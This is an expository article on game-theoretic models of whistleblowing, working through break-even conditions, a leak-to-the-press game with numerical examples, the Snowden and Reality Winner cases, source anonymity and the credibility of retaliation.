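# Game-theoretic models of whistleblowing: when a leak pays the leaker

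## The insider's choice as a game

A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who discloses its illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to stop them. *Whistleblowing*, Bigus and Momsen's survey of the law and economics of the subject, uses roughly this definition. It covers both a nurse who tells a regulator about an incompetent surgeon and Edward Snowden, who in 2013 gave journalists secret documents on mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

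Much of the research on whistleblowing consists of surveys, experiments and legal analysis. Economists and political scientists have also modelled it as a game, a situation in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The approach suits whistleblowing because an insider who speaks up does not know who will believe them or what the organisation will do to them, and both depend on people who are trying to guess what insiders will do.

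### Players and moves

The insider is someone in an institution who knows of wrongdoing and can disclose it. "Institution" here means the wrongdoer and its allies, who can suppress the information and punish the insider. The insider can go to an outlet (a journalist, newspaper or platform), which decides whether to publish, or to an investigator (such as a regulator or prosecutor), who decides whether to act. Few models include all four players, and some add colleagues or the general public.

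In the usual order of moves, wrongdoing occurs, the insider discovers it, and the insider then stays silent or discloses it. An internal report goes to a superior or a compliance office, an external report to a regulator or other outside authority, and a leak to someone outside the institution, usually a journalist, without the institution's permission. Bigus and Momsen note that an internal report spares the company's reputation but works only if the person who receives it wants the misconduct to stop. The recipient then decides whether to believe the insider and act. The institution can respond with censorship (stopping a leak from being published or spreading), unmasking (finding out who the leaker is), and retaliation (any harm to the insider, from dismissal to prosecution). In some models the institution also moves before the insider, by announcing what it will do to anyone who talks.

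Nearly every model uses the same few ideas. A payoff is a number that measures how good or bad an outcome is for a player, counting money, fear, satisfaction and anything else the player cares about. The expected payoff of a choice is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For example, a leak that brings 100 with probability 0.4 and −50 with probability 0.6 has an expected payoff of 10. Backward induction means solving a game by working out the last decision first and reasoning back to the beginning. An insider who reasons this way can disregard the threat of dismissal if the institution would lose more than it gained by firing someone who reports. Commitment is the ability to fix a future action in advance and be believed. For example, a firm can write contracts that automatically cancel the share options of any employee who talks, a punishment it might not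 otherwise bother with once the story was out.

Private information is what one player knows and another does not. For instance, the insider knows whether the accusation is true, while the investigator has only the accusation. Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If 80 of every 100 reports are genuine, and colleagues back 60% of the genuine ones and 20% of the malicious ones, they back 48 genuine reports and 4 malicious ones, so a report they back is genuine with probability 48/52, or about 92%. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a bad equilibrium, investigators might ignore every report because only cranks send them, so honest insiders stay silent.

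### The break-even probability

Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, a model of reporting in Britain's National Health Service, writes the insider's decision in a form simple enough to serve for the whole subject. Let B be the benefit to the insider if the recipient upholds the report, c the personal cost of making it, and P the punishment the insider suffers if the recipient rejects it. The insider pays c either way. An upheld report is therefore worth B − c, a rejected one −P − c, and silence 0. If p is the chance that the recipient upholds the report, the insider speaks when

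p(B − c) + (1 − p)(−P − c) > 0.

Multiplying out gives pB − (1 − p)P − c > 0. Gathering the terms in p gives p(B + P) > P + c, and so

p > (P + c) / (B + P).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the chance of success at which disclosing and staying silent are worth the same. With B = 100, c = 10 and P = 90, it is 100/190, or about 53%, so the insider needs slightly better than even odds. If a law or a decent employer cuts the punishment to 40, the break-even probability falls to 50/140, or about 36%. The units are arbitrary, so multiplying all three numbers by ten doesn't change the result.

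| Benefit B | Cost c | Punishment P | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 53% |
| 100 | 10 | 40 | 36% |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 92% |
| 200 | 10 | 90 | 34% |
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 111% (never reports) |

Reducing c helps the insider more than reducing P by the same amount, because the insider bears c whether the leak succeeds or fails, but P only if it fails. Starting from the first row, taking ten off the cost lowers the break-even probability to 47%, while taking ten off the punishment lowers it only to 50%. No punishment, however severe, can deter an insider who is sure of success and whose benefit exceeds the cost.

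That last result depends on Ercole's assumption that only rejected reporters suffer, which is probably the most doubtful part of the model. Bigus and Momsen observe that reputation and working relationships rarely recover once the whistleblower's identity is public, and they make no exception for people who turned out to be right. If the institution and the insider's colleagues inflict P whatever happens to the report, the condition becomes p > (P + c)/B. At P = 40 the insider now needs a 50% chance of success instead of 36%. At P = 90, even a report certain to succeed only breaks even.

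### What the insider gains

The last row of the table describes an insider who cares only about their own position and whom nobody rewards. With B = 0, the break-even probability is (P + c)/P, which is always above one, so the insider never leaks, whatever the chance of success. Removing the punishment does not change this, because the insider still loses c and gains nothing. Bigus and Momsen likewise conclude in their survey of the theory that protection limits what the insider loses, but that an insider also needs a reward or a motive of their own before they will speak. They quote the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales, who were surprised not that most employees keep quiet but "that some talk at all".

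B must therefore include some motive for reporting. *An economic model of whistle-blower policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) takes motives from psychology and sociology and turns each into a rule of behaviour. Some insiders want a clear conscience, some want to improve social welfare, and some want to impose costs on the employer. B can also include money, since US law pays some whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers.

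These motives enter the formula in different places. An insider who wants the harm to stop gains only if somebody acts, so the gain is part of B, and the graver the harm, the lower the chance of action they will accept. An insider who mainly wants to have told someone gets that relief even if the recipient discards the report, so the relief is subtracted from c. A vengeful insider may gain even from a false accusation, if it does damage before anyone checks it. A heavier fine on the employer raises B for the vengeful insider but has little effect on the one who mainly wants to have told someone. Heyes and Kapur accordingly found that the best policy depends on which motive the regulator attributes to whistleblowers. In general, that policy involves neither maximum penalties nor routine pursuit of every complaint, even when pursuing complaints costs the regulator nothing.

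*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Whistleblowing* (Ferrara and Ripepi, 2025) adds a moral cost that the employee bears for knowing and saying nothing. In the notation above, a moral cost of m lowers the break-even probability to (P + c − m)/(B + P). With B = 100, c = 10 and P = 90, a moral cost of 30 lowers it from 53% to 37%, nearly as much as cutting the punishment from 90 to 40 would.

Arce, in *Corporate Virtue*, has a similar term but leaves open whether it stands for the harm that wrongdoing does to everyone or for guilt by association, the fear of being implicated along with the wrongdoer. Under the second reading, even a selfish insider may report. Someone with nothing to gain from an upheld report, but 30 to lose by keeping quiet, will speak at P = 40 and c = 10 if the chance of success is above 50%. The claim that a selfish, unrewarded insider never reports therefore holds for bystanders,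 but an insider whom the scandal could later implicate may have selfish reasons to report first.

### Numbers that stand for other people's decisions

Both p and P depend mostly on other people's decisions, although the condition treats them as given. The chance of success depends on whether an investigator or outlet finds the insider credible, which depends on how many false reports they receive, whether other witnesses come forward, and whether colleagues back the story or attack the insider. Each insider's decision to speak or keep quiet therefore changes the odds for the next one.

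Ercole applies the condition to employment protection, which in that model lowers P and leaves p unchanged. Ercole argues from this that protection can raise the number of reports without raising the number that managers uphold. That is plausible for some hospitals, but it does not strictly follow from the formula. Where managers are certain to reject the report, p is zero, and an insider with any positive cost c stays silent however small the punishment. The extra reports have to come from insiders who overrate their chances or who benefit from speaking whatever the outcome.

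The institution also chooses the punishment, and it does so after the disclosure, when the damage may already be done and retaliation may do the institution more harm than good, so the threat may not be credible. The institution also has to know whom to punish. If it identifies the source only one time in three, a punishment of 90 has an expected value of 30, and with B = 100 and c = 10 the break-even probability drops from 53% to 31%. The chance of exposure is also not fixed. It depends on how hard the institution looks and on what the investigator's behaviour reveals. Most theoretical work on whistleblowing since 2008 replaces one of these fixed numbers with a player's choice and solves the larger game.

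### From collusion to whistleblowing

Economists first studied the opposite case, in which the wrongdoer pays an insider to keep quiet. Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), which became a journal article the following year, models an organisation with three levels: a principal at the top, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor between them who can see how well the agent does it. In one example, an engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces and reports to an owner who observes only that the goods arrived. If the owner can see every payment inside the firm, paying the engineer a fixed wage removes any reason to lie. If the worker and the engineer can make hidden transfers to each other, which in practice are more often favours than cash, the engineer under-reports the faults and the two share what the owner overpays. In this extreme case, the owner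 learns nothing, whatever the engineer is paid, and would do better not to employ one.

Insiders who talk got less attention. Arce, writing after the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had extended protection to whistleblowers in public companies, still called the economic literature sparse. Models appeared more often from 2008. In *Public Disclosure Private Revelation or Silence* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2008), a manager commits to a schedule of penalties, and an employee then keeps quiet, tells the manager or discloses publicly. The manager and the employee each privately know how much weight they put on social versus personal payoffs. In this game, a graver violation does not always make public disclosure more likely, since a manager may be willing to fix a grave violation after hearing of it privately.

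In the same year Ting, a political scientist at Columbia University, modelled an employee who can go over a manager's head to a politician. He found that protecting such employees can backfire by weakening the manager's control over how hard they work. If the manager already leans towards approving projects, the politician may do best to ban whistleblowing.

Other papers applied the approach to new settings. *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* (Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, 2014) studies a whistleblower who can alert a higher court to a lower court's disobedience, and concludes that the signal is most informative when it is rare. *Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing* (Felli and Hortala-Vallve, 2016) links Tirole's concern with collusion to whistleblowing. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró I Miquel, 2019) shows how a wrongdoer can use an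 investigator's reaction to a report to aim threats at the person who made it.

Formal models of whistleblowing had existed in economics and political science for more than a decade when *Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) stated that "there is no formal model of whistleblowing". The paper came from computer scientists at Cambridge, who drew comparisons with their own field, where the nearest thing they found was a puzzle about two prisoners planning an escape while a warden watches. Their game includes a journalist, whom the earlier models mostly leave out. The insider takes documents to the journalist, who may not believe them, and the institution may manage to censor the story. Insiders in the economists' models tend to address a manager, a regulator, a politician or a court instead.

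## A full model of a leak to the press

The condition p > (P + c)/(B + P) models only the insider's decision, while the Cambridge game also lets the institution respond. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues call the insider Alice and the journalist Duncan. Max is the boss whose wrongdoing Alice wants to expose, Tom is an ally who can intimidate people on Max's behalf, and Harry is a regulator who would like to help Alice. The World is the public, which judges the story if it comes out. To solve the game, the researchers merge Max and Tom into one opponent, the institution. Only Alice and the institution make choices. The journalist, the public and the regulator act with fixed probabilities that both players know.

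### The order of moves

Alice moves first. If she keeps quiet, both sides get 0. If she takes her documents to the journalist, he trusts her with probability w. If he doesn't trust her, he drops the story and leaves her slightly worse off. If he does, he may contact the institution to check the facts, and the institution can then try to block the story.

If it doesn't, the journalist publishes. The institution then decides whether to spend H on censorship without knowing how the public will react. With probability x the public sides with the institution, and the story fails with or without censorship. With probability y the public sides with the journalist, and the story spreads despite any censorship. Otherwise the public is neutral, and the story fails only if the institution has paid for censorship.

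Finally, the institution decides whether to spend I on unmasking Alice. If it doesn't, she stays anonymous. If the story has sunk, the regulator plays no part, and an unmasked Alice goes to jail. If the story is out, the regulator shields an unmasked Alice with probability z, and she goes free. Otherwise she goes to jail.

Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues leave the payoffs as letters. The numbers beside them in this table are invented, to give an example to work with.

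| Outcome | Alice | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps quiet | 0 | 0 |
| Journalist doesn't trust Alice | a = −1 | 0 |
| Institution blocks the story before publication | b = −10 | B = −1 |
| Story censored, Alice in jail | c = −20 | C = 1 |
| Story censored, Alice anonymous | d = −2 | D = −1 |
| Story out, Alice anonymous | e = 10 | E = −10 |
| Story out, Alice known but shielded | f = 10 | F = −10 |
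| Story out, Alice in jail | g = −5 | G = −8 |

In this example, a published story lowers the institution's payoff by 10, and jailing Alice recovers 2 of that, perhaps because it frightens the next leaker. For Alice, jail is much worse if the public never learns why she is there.

### Solving it from the last move

Backward induction starts with the unmasking decision. After censorship, the institution gets C − I if it unmasks Alice and D if it leaves her alone, so it unmasks her if

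C − I ≥ D.

After publication, unmasking leads to F with probability z, because the regulator steps in, and to G otherwise. The institution unmasks her if

zF + (1 − z)G − I ≥ E.

Write V for the better of the two options after censorship and U for the better of the two after publication. If the institution pays for censorship, the story sinks unless the public backs the journalist, so the institution can expect (1 − y)V + yU − H. If it doesn't pay, the story sinks only when the public backs the institution, and it can expect xV + (1 − x)U. Subtracting the second from the first shows that the institution censors if

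(1 − x − y)(V − U) ≥ H.

The first bracket is the chance that the public is neutral, the only case where censorship changes anything. The second is how much the institution gains if the story is suppressed.

One step earlier, the institution blocks publication if B is at least as large as both of those sums. Alice then works out her expected payoff, A, if the journalist trusts her, and she leaks if (1 − w)a + wA is greater than 0.

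The paper's method of solution is sound, but its printed inequalities contain slips, so they differ from the conditions above, which follow from its list of payoffs. The paper gives C + I ≥ D as the condition for unmasking after censorship, which would make the institution more willing to look for Alice as the cost of searching rose. For unmasking after publication it gives zG + (1 − z)E + I ≥ F, which, with the letters as listed, has jail where the regulator's protection should be. In the condition for censorship, z appears where y belongs. The two unmasking conditions make sense if I is negative and E stands for jail, F for anonymity and G for impunity, so the lettering probably changed between drafts.

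### A worked example

Suppose that w = 0.5, x = 0.2, y = 0.3 and z = 0.4, that censorship costs H = 3 and unmasking costs I = 1, and that the institution cannot block the story beforehand.

After censorship, unmasking Alice gives the institution 1 − 1 = 0 and leaving her alone gives −1, so it unmasks her. After publication, unmasking her gives 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−8) − 1 = −9.8, slightly better than the −10 from leaving her alone, so it also unmasks her. Censorship is therefore worth 0.5 × (0 + 9.8) = 4.9 to the institution, which exceeds its cost of 3, so the institution chooses to censor.

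Alice can foresee all this. If the journalist trusts her, the story doesn't come out with probability 0.7, and she gets −20. With probability 0.3 it comes out, and she gets 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = 1. Her expected payoff if he trusts her is therefore −14 + 0.3 = −13.7. Averaging that with the −1 she gets if he turns her away gives −7.35, so she keeps quiet.

Small changes in the costs and probabilities can reverse that decision. In the table, each row changes only what its first column lists.

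| Change | Unmasks after censorship | Unmasks after publication | Censors | Value of the leak to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | yes | −7.35 |
| Unmasking costs 3 | no | no | yes | +0.3 |
| Censorship costs 6 | yes | yes | no | −2.1 |
| Regulator shields with z = 0.6 | yes | no | yes | −6 |
| Censorship costs 6 and z = 0.6 | yes | no | no | +1.5 |

Making Alice harder to find gives the biggest single improvement. At I = 3 the institution still censors the story, but it no longer gains by looking for her, and a censored leak lowers her payoff by 2 instead of 20.

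Raising I improves Alice's payoff in steps, because the institution searches only when it expects to gain more than I. It gains 1.2 on average from unmasking her after publication (0.6 × 2, since the regulator may step in) and 2 after censorship. Raising I from 1 to 1.9 therefore stops the search only after publication, which improves her payoff from −7.35 to −6. Raising it to 2.1 also stops the search after censorship and brings her payoff to +0.3. A security measure that raises I to just below 2 leaves her almost as exposed as before.

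A stronger regulator alone improves Alice's position by only 1.35, because the regulator acts only if the story comes out and the institution usually suppresses it. More expensive censorship alone improves her position by 5.25, but that isn't enough either, because the institution still finds her whether or not the story comes out. Together, the two changes improve her position by 8.85, because the story now comes out 80% of the time and the institution then has too little to gain from looking for her.

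Trust can work against Alice. At I = 1, raising w from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the value of the leak from −7.35 to −12.43, because she loses much less if the journalist turns her away than if the journalist trusts her. At I = 3 she gains from being trusted, and leaks if the chance of being trusted is above 38%.

### What Alice has to know

All of this assumes that Alice knows the probabilities and the institution's costs, and she would have to know them rather well. Suppose she knows that the leak is worth +0.3 to her if unmasking costs the institution 3 and −7.35 if it costs 1, but she isn't sure which cost is right. She should leak only if she is more than 96% sure that it is 3.

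The leaker's decision is just as sensitive to the public's reaction. At I = 3, the leak is worth making if the chance that the public backs the journalist is 30%, but not if it is 25%. Opinion can move that far after a story has broken, and it is even less certain before anybody has read the story. The public's reaction also depends on earlier leaks, which a game with a single leaker leaves out. For example, the first newspaper story about the film producer Harvey Weinstein changed how the public received the accusations that followed.

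Even with perfect knowledge, a positive expected payoff may not be enough to make Alice leak. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues solve the game for risk-neutral players, who care only about the average payoff, and note that the same method works for players who dislike risk. In the version worth +0.3 to Alice, she gets −1 in 50% of cases, −2 in 35%, and 10 in the 15% where the story comes out. Most people would probably want better odds before risking their careers.

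### Blocking the story first

So far the institution has had no chance to stop the story before publication, but journalists usually ask the people they accuse for a response, which gives it that chance. Suppose Alice is hard to find (I = 3), so that the leak is worth +0.3 to her without blocking, and the institution can block the story for a payoff of B = −1. If it lets the story go ahead, the best it can expect is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−10) − 3 = −6.7, so it blocks the story. Alice then gets b = −10 whenever the journalist trusts her, and the value of the leak falls to 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−10) = −5.5.

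The leak would survive only if blocking it cost the institution more than 6.7. That could happen if a failed attempt to block it became a story itself, or if the outlet had the money to fight in court. In the Weinstein case, according to Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues, the threat of defamation suits and legal bills could stop a story for as long as the public was indifferent.

Blocking can leave Alice better off. At I = 1 the institution also blocks the story, and she again gets −5.5, instead of the −7.35 she would have got without the blocking. An insider whom the institution would find and jail after publication loses less if it blocks the story, assuming that b is milder than c. In the game, the institution also doesn't search for her after blocking the story, which is hard to believe, since it has just learned that somebody is talking to the press.

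### Going straight to a regulator

Alice can also skip the press. To represent this, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues set w = 1 and y = 1 and give the institution an infinitely bad payoff for trying to block, so it only has to decide whether to unmask her. With the original numbers the institution unmasks her, and she gets 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = +1, compared with −7.35 for going to the press. If unmasking reduces the institution's payoff by 3, it doesn't unmask her and she gets 10.

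In a halfway version, the journalist takes the story to the regulator without publishing it first. This version keeps w = 0.5. With blocking switched off, Alice gets 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0, so she is indifferent.

The case for the direct route assumes that the regulator always takes up the report (w = 1). If the regulator might ignore it, and an ignored report lowers Alice's payoff by 1, she needs more than a 50% chance that it will be taken up. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports that the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, receives tens of thousands of tips a year and has 30 to 50 staff. At 20,000 tips and 50 staff, that is 400 tips per person per year, which is a reason to doubt that Alice's chance is that high.

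Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues are themselves doubtful about regulators. British banks mis-sold payment protection insurance on a huge scale before regulators stepped in, and an incompetent breast surgeon performed unnecessary operations on more than 1,000 patients over 14 years. The researchers suggest studying which of the world's thousands of regulators have a usable channel for whistleblowers, since this might show which are serious and which are protecting their industry. Tax authorities do well by this measure because they want the money, and many pay for information.

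By setting f equal to e, the example also leaves out the limits of a regulator's protection. A regulator may keep Alice out of jail without getting her another job in the industry. More than 40 British construction firms each paid £3,000 a year for access to a secret blacklist of over 3,000 people, including whistleblowers and workers who had raised safety concerns. If being shielded but known is worth −2 to Alice instead of 10, the value of the direct route falls from +1 to −3.8.

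A confidential channel may not hide the whistleblower either. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, point out that an organisation can learn of a report from the audit that follows, without seeing the report itself. If only a few employees knew of the problem, the organisation then knows roughly whom to suspect.

### The Snowden case

Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), had seen what happened to people who complained internally. According to Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues, the complaints went nowhere for years, and some complainants, such as Bill Binney, faced FBI action. Snowden went to the press instead.

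The paper applies the game to Snowden's case. The public was more or less neutral, since people in government mostly saw him as a traitor and people in the technology industry mostly saw him as a whistleblower. The agency had the power to unmask him, and the US constitution protected the journalist. The Russian government took the regulator's place and was strong enough to protect Snowden by giving him asylum. The story therefore came out and Snowden escaped punishment, which is outcome f on the paper's list of payoffs. The paper prints g, the letter for jail, which fits the suspicion that the lettering changed.

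Polls support the assumption of a neutral public. The Pew Research Center's *NSA coverage wins Pulitzer, but Americans remain divided on Snowden leaks* (Motel, 2014) reports that in January 2014, 45% of Americans thought the leaks had served the public interest and 43% thought they had harmed it, compared with 49% and 44% the previous June. But 56% wanted the government to prosecute Snowden, so a person can welcome a story and still want its source in court. The game can't represent this, because its single public reaction decides only whether the story survives.

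The game also implies that, when the public is neutral, censorship works if the institution incurs H. The documents came out, so either the agency found H too high or it never had the choice because newspapers in two countries were working on the story.

The protection has lasted, and Snowden was still living in Moscow in October 2026. His lawyer said then that Snowden's wife and children were going through the ordinary procedure for Russian citizenship, according to Lenta.ru's *Адвокат рассказал о получении российского гражданства женой и детьми Сноудена* (2026). Counting this as f = 10 is generous, though, because he can't go home without facing trial.

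The model fits Snowden's case least well at the unmasking stage. He understood surveillance well enough to hide until he chose to reveal himself, but the game doesn't let the insider reveal herself. An insider who goes public saves the institution the whole of I, so in the example the institution would always go after her. In exchange she may gain credibility, and perhaps public support that makes her harder to punish. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues treat cases like Snowden's as rare. For them, the typical insider knows nothing about surveillance and faces a medium-sized company or a hospital.

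### A journalist who acts

Journalists in the game either trust Alice or don't, but real journalists also make mistakes, keep records and face pressure from the state. Before presenting the formal game, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues note that if the institution can coerce the journalist, the leak may fail and Alice may be exposed. The equations leave out these factors and represent the journalist only by w.

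The case of Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor in Georgia, shows how much the models leave out. An FBI agent's *Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017) sets out the evidence. Winner printed a top-secret report on 9 May 2017 and mailed it to a news outlet. On 30 May the outlet gave a copy to the agency that had written the report. The agency saw creases in the pages, which suggested that somebody had printed the report and carried it out by hand. Its records showed that six people had printed it, of whom only Winner had been in e-mail contact with the outlet from her desk computer. She confessed to the FBI on 3 June and was later sentenced to five years and three months in prison (US Department of Justice, *Federal Government Contractor Sentenced for Removing and Transmitting Classified Materials*).

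In the game, an outlet that checks facts with the institution risks that the institution will block the story. Here, the outlet's check instead gave the agency the evidence it needed to find the source. In the example, this is like reducing I from 3 to 1, which lowers the payoff from leaking from +0.3 to −7.35.

A government can also try to get the leaker's name from the journalist. The constitutional protection that Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues counted on in the Snowden case looks weaker in 2026 than it did when they wrote. According to the court opinion *In re Natanson* (2026), the US attorney general rescinded a rule that had broadly barred prosecutors from forcing journalists to give evidence in leak investigations. The new rules, in force since May 2025, expressly allow search warrants. In January 2026 the FBI searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a reporter at *The Washington Post*,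 and took her electronic devices. Richer and Tucker (2026) report in *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say* that the department later demanded testimony from reporters at the *Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, then dropped the demands.

The courts have pushed back, but only partly. In the Natanson case, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) overruled the government's objections and upheld a magistrate judge's decision to review the seized material. In November a federal appeals court told a trial judge to narrow an order requiring LinkedIn to hand over journalists' communications, but refused to quash it. Kunzelman (2026), in *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications*, reports that the journalists had worked on nearly 1,000 stories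 in the 18 months the order covered, and that the original order would have exposed every confidential source they had dealt with on the site.

A source in one of the other stories could have been exposed because of the leak under investigation, despite having no part in it. So Alice's risk depends partly on what the journalist's other sources have done, which she can't find out.

### Small groups of possible sources

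Winner was one of six people who had printed the document. Computer scientists use the term "anonymity set" for the people who could feasibly be the source. Snowden's contained tens of thousands of NSA technical staff. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues also reviewed the cases published by Public Concern at Work, a British whistleblowing charity, and found that the set was small in most of them and sometimes contained only one person. Encryption gives little protection to someone whose boss already knows that nobody else could have had the information. The charity mostly advises people to find the right authority to talk to and rarely suggests leaking anonymously.

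The game includes group size only implicitly, through I. If N people could be the source and nothing distinguishes them, a guess is right one time in N, and the institution must spend money to do better. If N = 1, it has nothing to spend money on, so I is close to 0, and in the example the institution always unmasks Alice if she leaks.

The group of suspects also shrinks when the institution combines two facts. Suppose that six people have seen a document and that the journalist received it through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Millions of people use Signal, so the second fact alone does not identify the source. But if only two of the six have it on their phones, the institution has two suspects, and if only Alice has it, she is the source. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues give nearly the same example when they criticise newspapers' instructions for sources, none of which help readers work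 out who else could be suspected. They add that the Tor browser, which hides what a person is reading, can make its user stand out to anyone watching the network.

This may help to explain why so few whistleblowers try to stay anonymous. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* puts the share at 13%. It attributes the low figure to sampling bias and the whistleblowers' distress, and still recommends anonymous tips. Its sample is likely to favour people who became known, but some of them may also have realised that everyone at work would guess who they were.

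### Three levers

Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues name three ways technology could help a leaker. It could make the leaker harder to unmask, help the leaker and the journalist trust each other, or shorten the time to publication, ideally to nothing. The worked example suggests that the three depend on one another.

Instant publication removes the institution's chance to block the story. This raises Alice's payoff from −5.5 to +0.3 when she is hard to find (I = 3), but lowers it from −5.5 to −7.35 when she is easy to find. She could go further by dropping the journalist and posting the documents online, which raises w to 1 and, at I = 3, makes the leak worth 1.6. But someone with few followers gets less attention than a newspaper, and if the chance that the public rallies to the story drops from 30% to below about 17%, her payoff is negative again. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues also wonder whether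 Twitter would then take over Duncan's role, since a platform can refuse to carry a post.

Security engineers have traditionally tried to make sources harder to unmask, and in the example this helps Alice the most. But an app for leaking may incriminate a source if it is found on a confiscated phone, so Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues argued that a newspaper that wants sources to use such software should include it in every copy of its ordinary news app.

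*CoverDrop* (Ahmed-Rengers, Vasile and colleagues, 2022) draws on two workshops with British news organisations, which led to the conclusion that the weak point was first contact and the building of trust. It describes a system that carries secure messages inside a news app, so that the app's ordinary readers provide cover for the few who are writing to a journalist. According to the University of Cambridge, *The Guardian* was the first news organisation to adopt it. The developers, some of them from the newspaper, described the design in *CoverDrop White Paper* (Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues, 2025). The system enlarges only the group of people who might have contacted the newspaper. Six people would still have printed Winner's document, although the system might have removed the e-mail trail that separated her from the other five.

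Trust is the least studied lever, according to Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues. Editors must watch for impostors sent to discredit them, but the evidence that would prove a source genuine, such as a staff card, would also be enough to convict them. The researchers suggest that the source send a photo of the card in a message that disappears after five minutes, as a substitute for showing it across a table in a pub. Clumsy tools also make leaking harder. Snowden first approached the journalist Glenn Greenwald, who found encrypted e-mail too much trouble, so Snowden had to reach him through another journalist, Laura Poitras.

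By the arithmetic above, better trust is worth having only when the leaker is hard to find. At I = 1, its main effect is to make Alice more likely to go to jail.

### Changing the game: the example of software flaws

Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues end with a case in which people escaped a bad game by changing its rules. Until about 2004 or 2005, a researcher who told a software company about a security flaw risked being sued and forced to promise silence, while the flaw went unfixed. Researchers therefore published flaws anonymously on a public mailing list. They got no credit, and companies had to rush out repairs while criminals were already using the flaws.

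They call this a Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than cooperation would. The payoffs here are invented for illustration. If the researcher reports privately and the company fixes the flaw, the researcher gets 5 and the company gets −2. If the company threatens to sue instead, the researcher gets −5 and the company gets 0. If the researcher publishes anonymously, the researcher gets 1 and the company gets −6. A company that has received a private report prefers 0 to −2, so it threatens to sue. The researcher expects this and publishes, so they get 1 and −6 instead of 5 and −2.

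The solution was responsible disclosure, in which the researcher tells the company first and publishes after a set period. Threats no longer keep the flaw secret, so the company chooses between a payoff of −2 for a repair and −6 for publication, and it repairs the flaw.

An insider can copy only part of this approach. The deadline works because the researcher can safely tell the company about the flaw. If Alice gives her employer 90 days to stop cheating its customers, it can use that time to identify her, and if few people knew about the cheating, it won't need that long. Researchers also tend to deal with the same companies repeatedly, so both sides have a reputation to protect, whereas most insiders do this only once. And anyone can test a software flaw, while Alice's accusation may rest on documents that only her employer can authenticate.

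The idea that carries over best is to bring in a third party. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues found that companies outside the technology industry still answered responsible disclosure with legal threats. The researchers now report flaws in payment systems to banking regulators, such as the US Federal Reserve or the European Central Bank, rather than to the banks. In their experience this removes the threat of a lawsuit and pushes the whole industry to fix the problem. However, they don't work for the banks, so they don't risk being sacked as an employee who leaks would.

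## When the threat of retaliation is credible

In the worked example based on the game by Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues, the institution gained 2 by jailing Alice after her story came out. That gain needs explaining, because punishing her repairs none of the damage, requires lawyers and management time, and may bring more bad press. If the institution cared only about this one leak, its threat to punish her would not be credible.

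### The next insider

An institution that expects more leaks may punish one leaker to discourage others. Suppose that in each later period, with probability q, another insider has something damaging and would leak it if they weren't afraid of punishment. Each leak would reduce the institution's payoff by L, and punishing a leaker would reduce it by k. If the institution punishes the first leaker, later insiders expect the same treatment and keep quiet. If it doesn't, they leak whenever they have something to leak.

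The institution gives a loss in the next period a weight δ between 0 and 1, a loss in the period after that δ², and so on. Letting the leaker go therefore costs it

δqL + δ²qL + δ³qL + … = δqL/(1 − δ),

and punishment pays if

k ≤ δqL/(1 − δ).

With k = 2, L = 10 and q = 0.1, retaliation costs an institution 2. If δ = 0.9, the benefit is 0.9 × 0.1 × 10/0.1 = 9, so the threat is credible. The threat is credible in this example only when δ is above 2/3. At δ = 0.5, for instance, the benefit falls to 0.5 × 0.1 × 10/0.5 = 1, which is less than the cost. A government minister who expects to leave office within the year, or a firm close to bankruptcy, has less reason to punish a leaker to deter others than a permanent agency that expects to keep secrets for decades.

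The condition assumes that one punishment silences everybody. Some insiders will leak anyway, and the institution then has to suffer the leak and pay for another punishment to keep its reputation. If a share s of would-be leakers are like this, the condition becomes

k ≤ δq[(1 − s)L − sk]/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.9, the right-hand side falls from 9 to 3.6 when half of would-be leakers are undeterred (s = 0.5), which is still enough to make punishment worthwhile. Once about 65% are undeterred, the institution does better to stop punishing leakers.

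The threat can also fail if the institution knows which leak will be the last. It gains nothing by punishing the last leaker, since there is nobody left to deter. The last insider therefore leaks whatever happened earlier, so punishing the one before is pointless too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first leak. In 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a small doubt about the other side's character can prevent this. They were writing about firms that start price wars to keep competitors out of a market, but the argument also applies to leaks.

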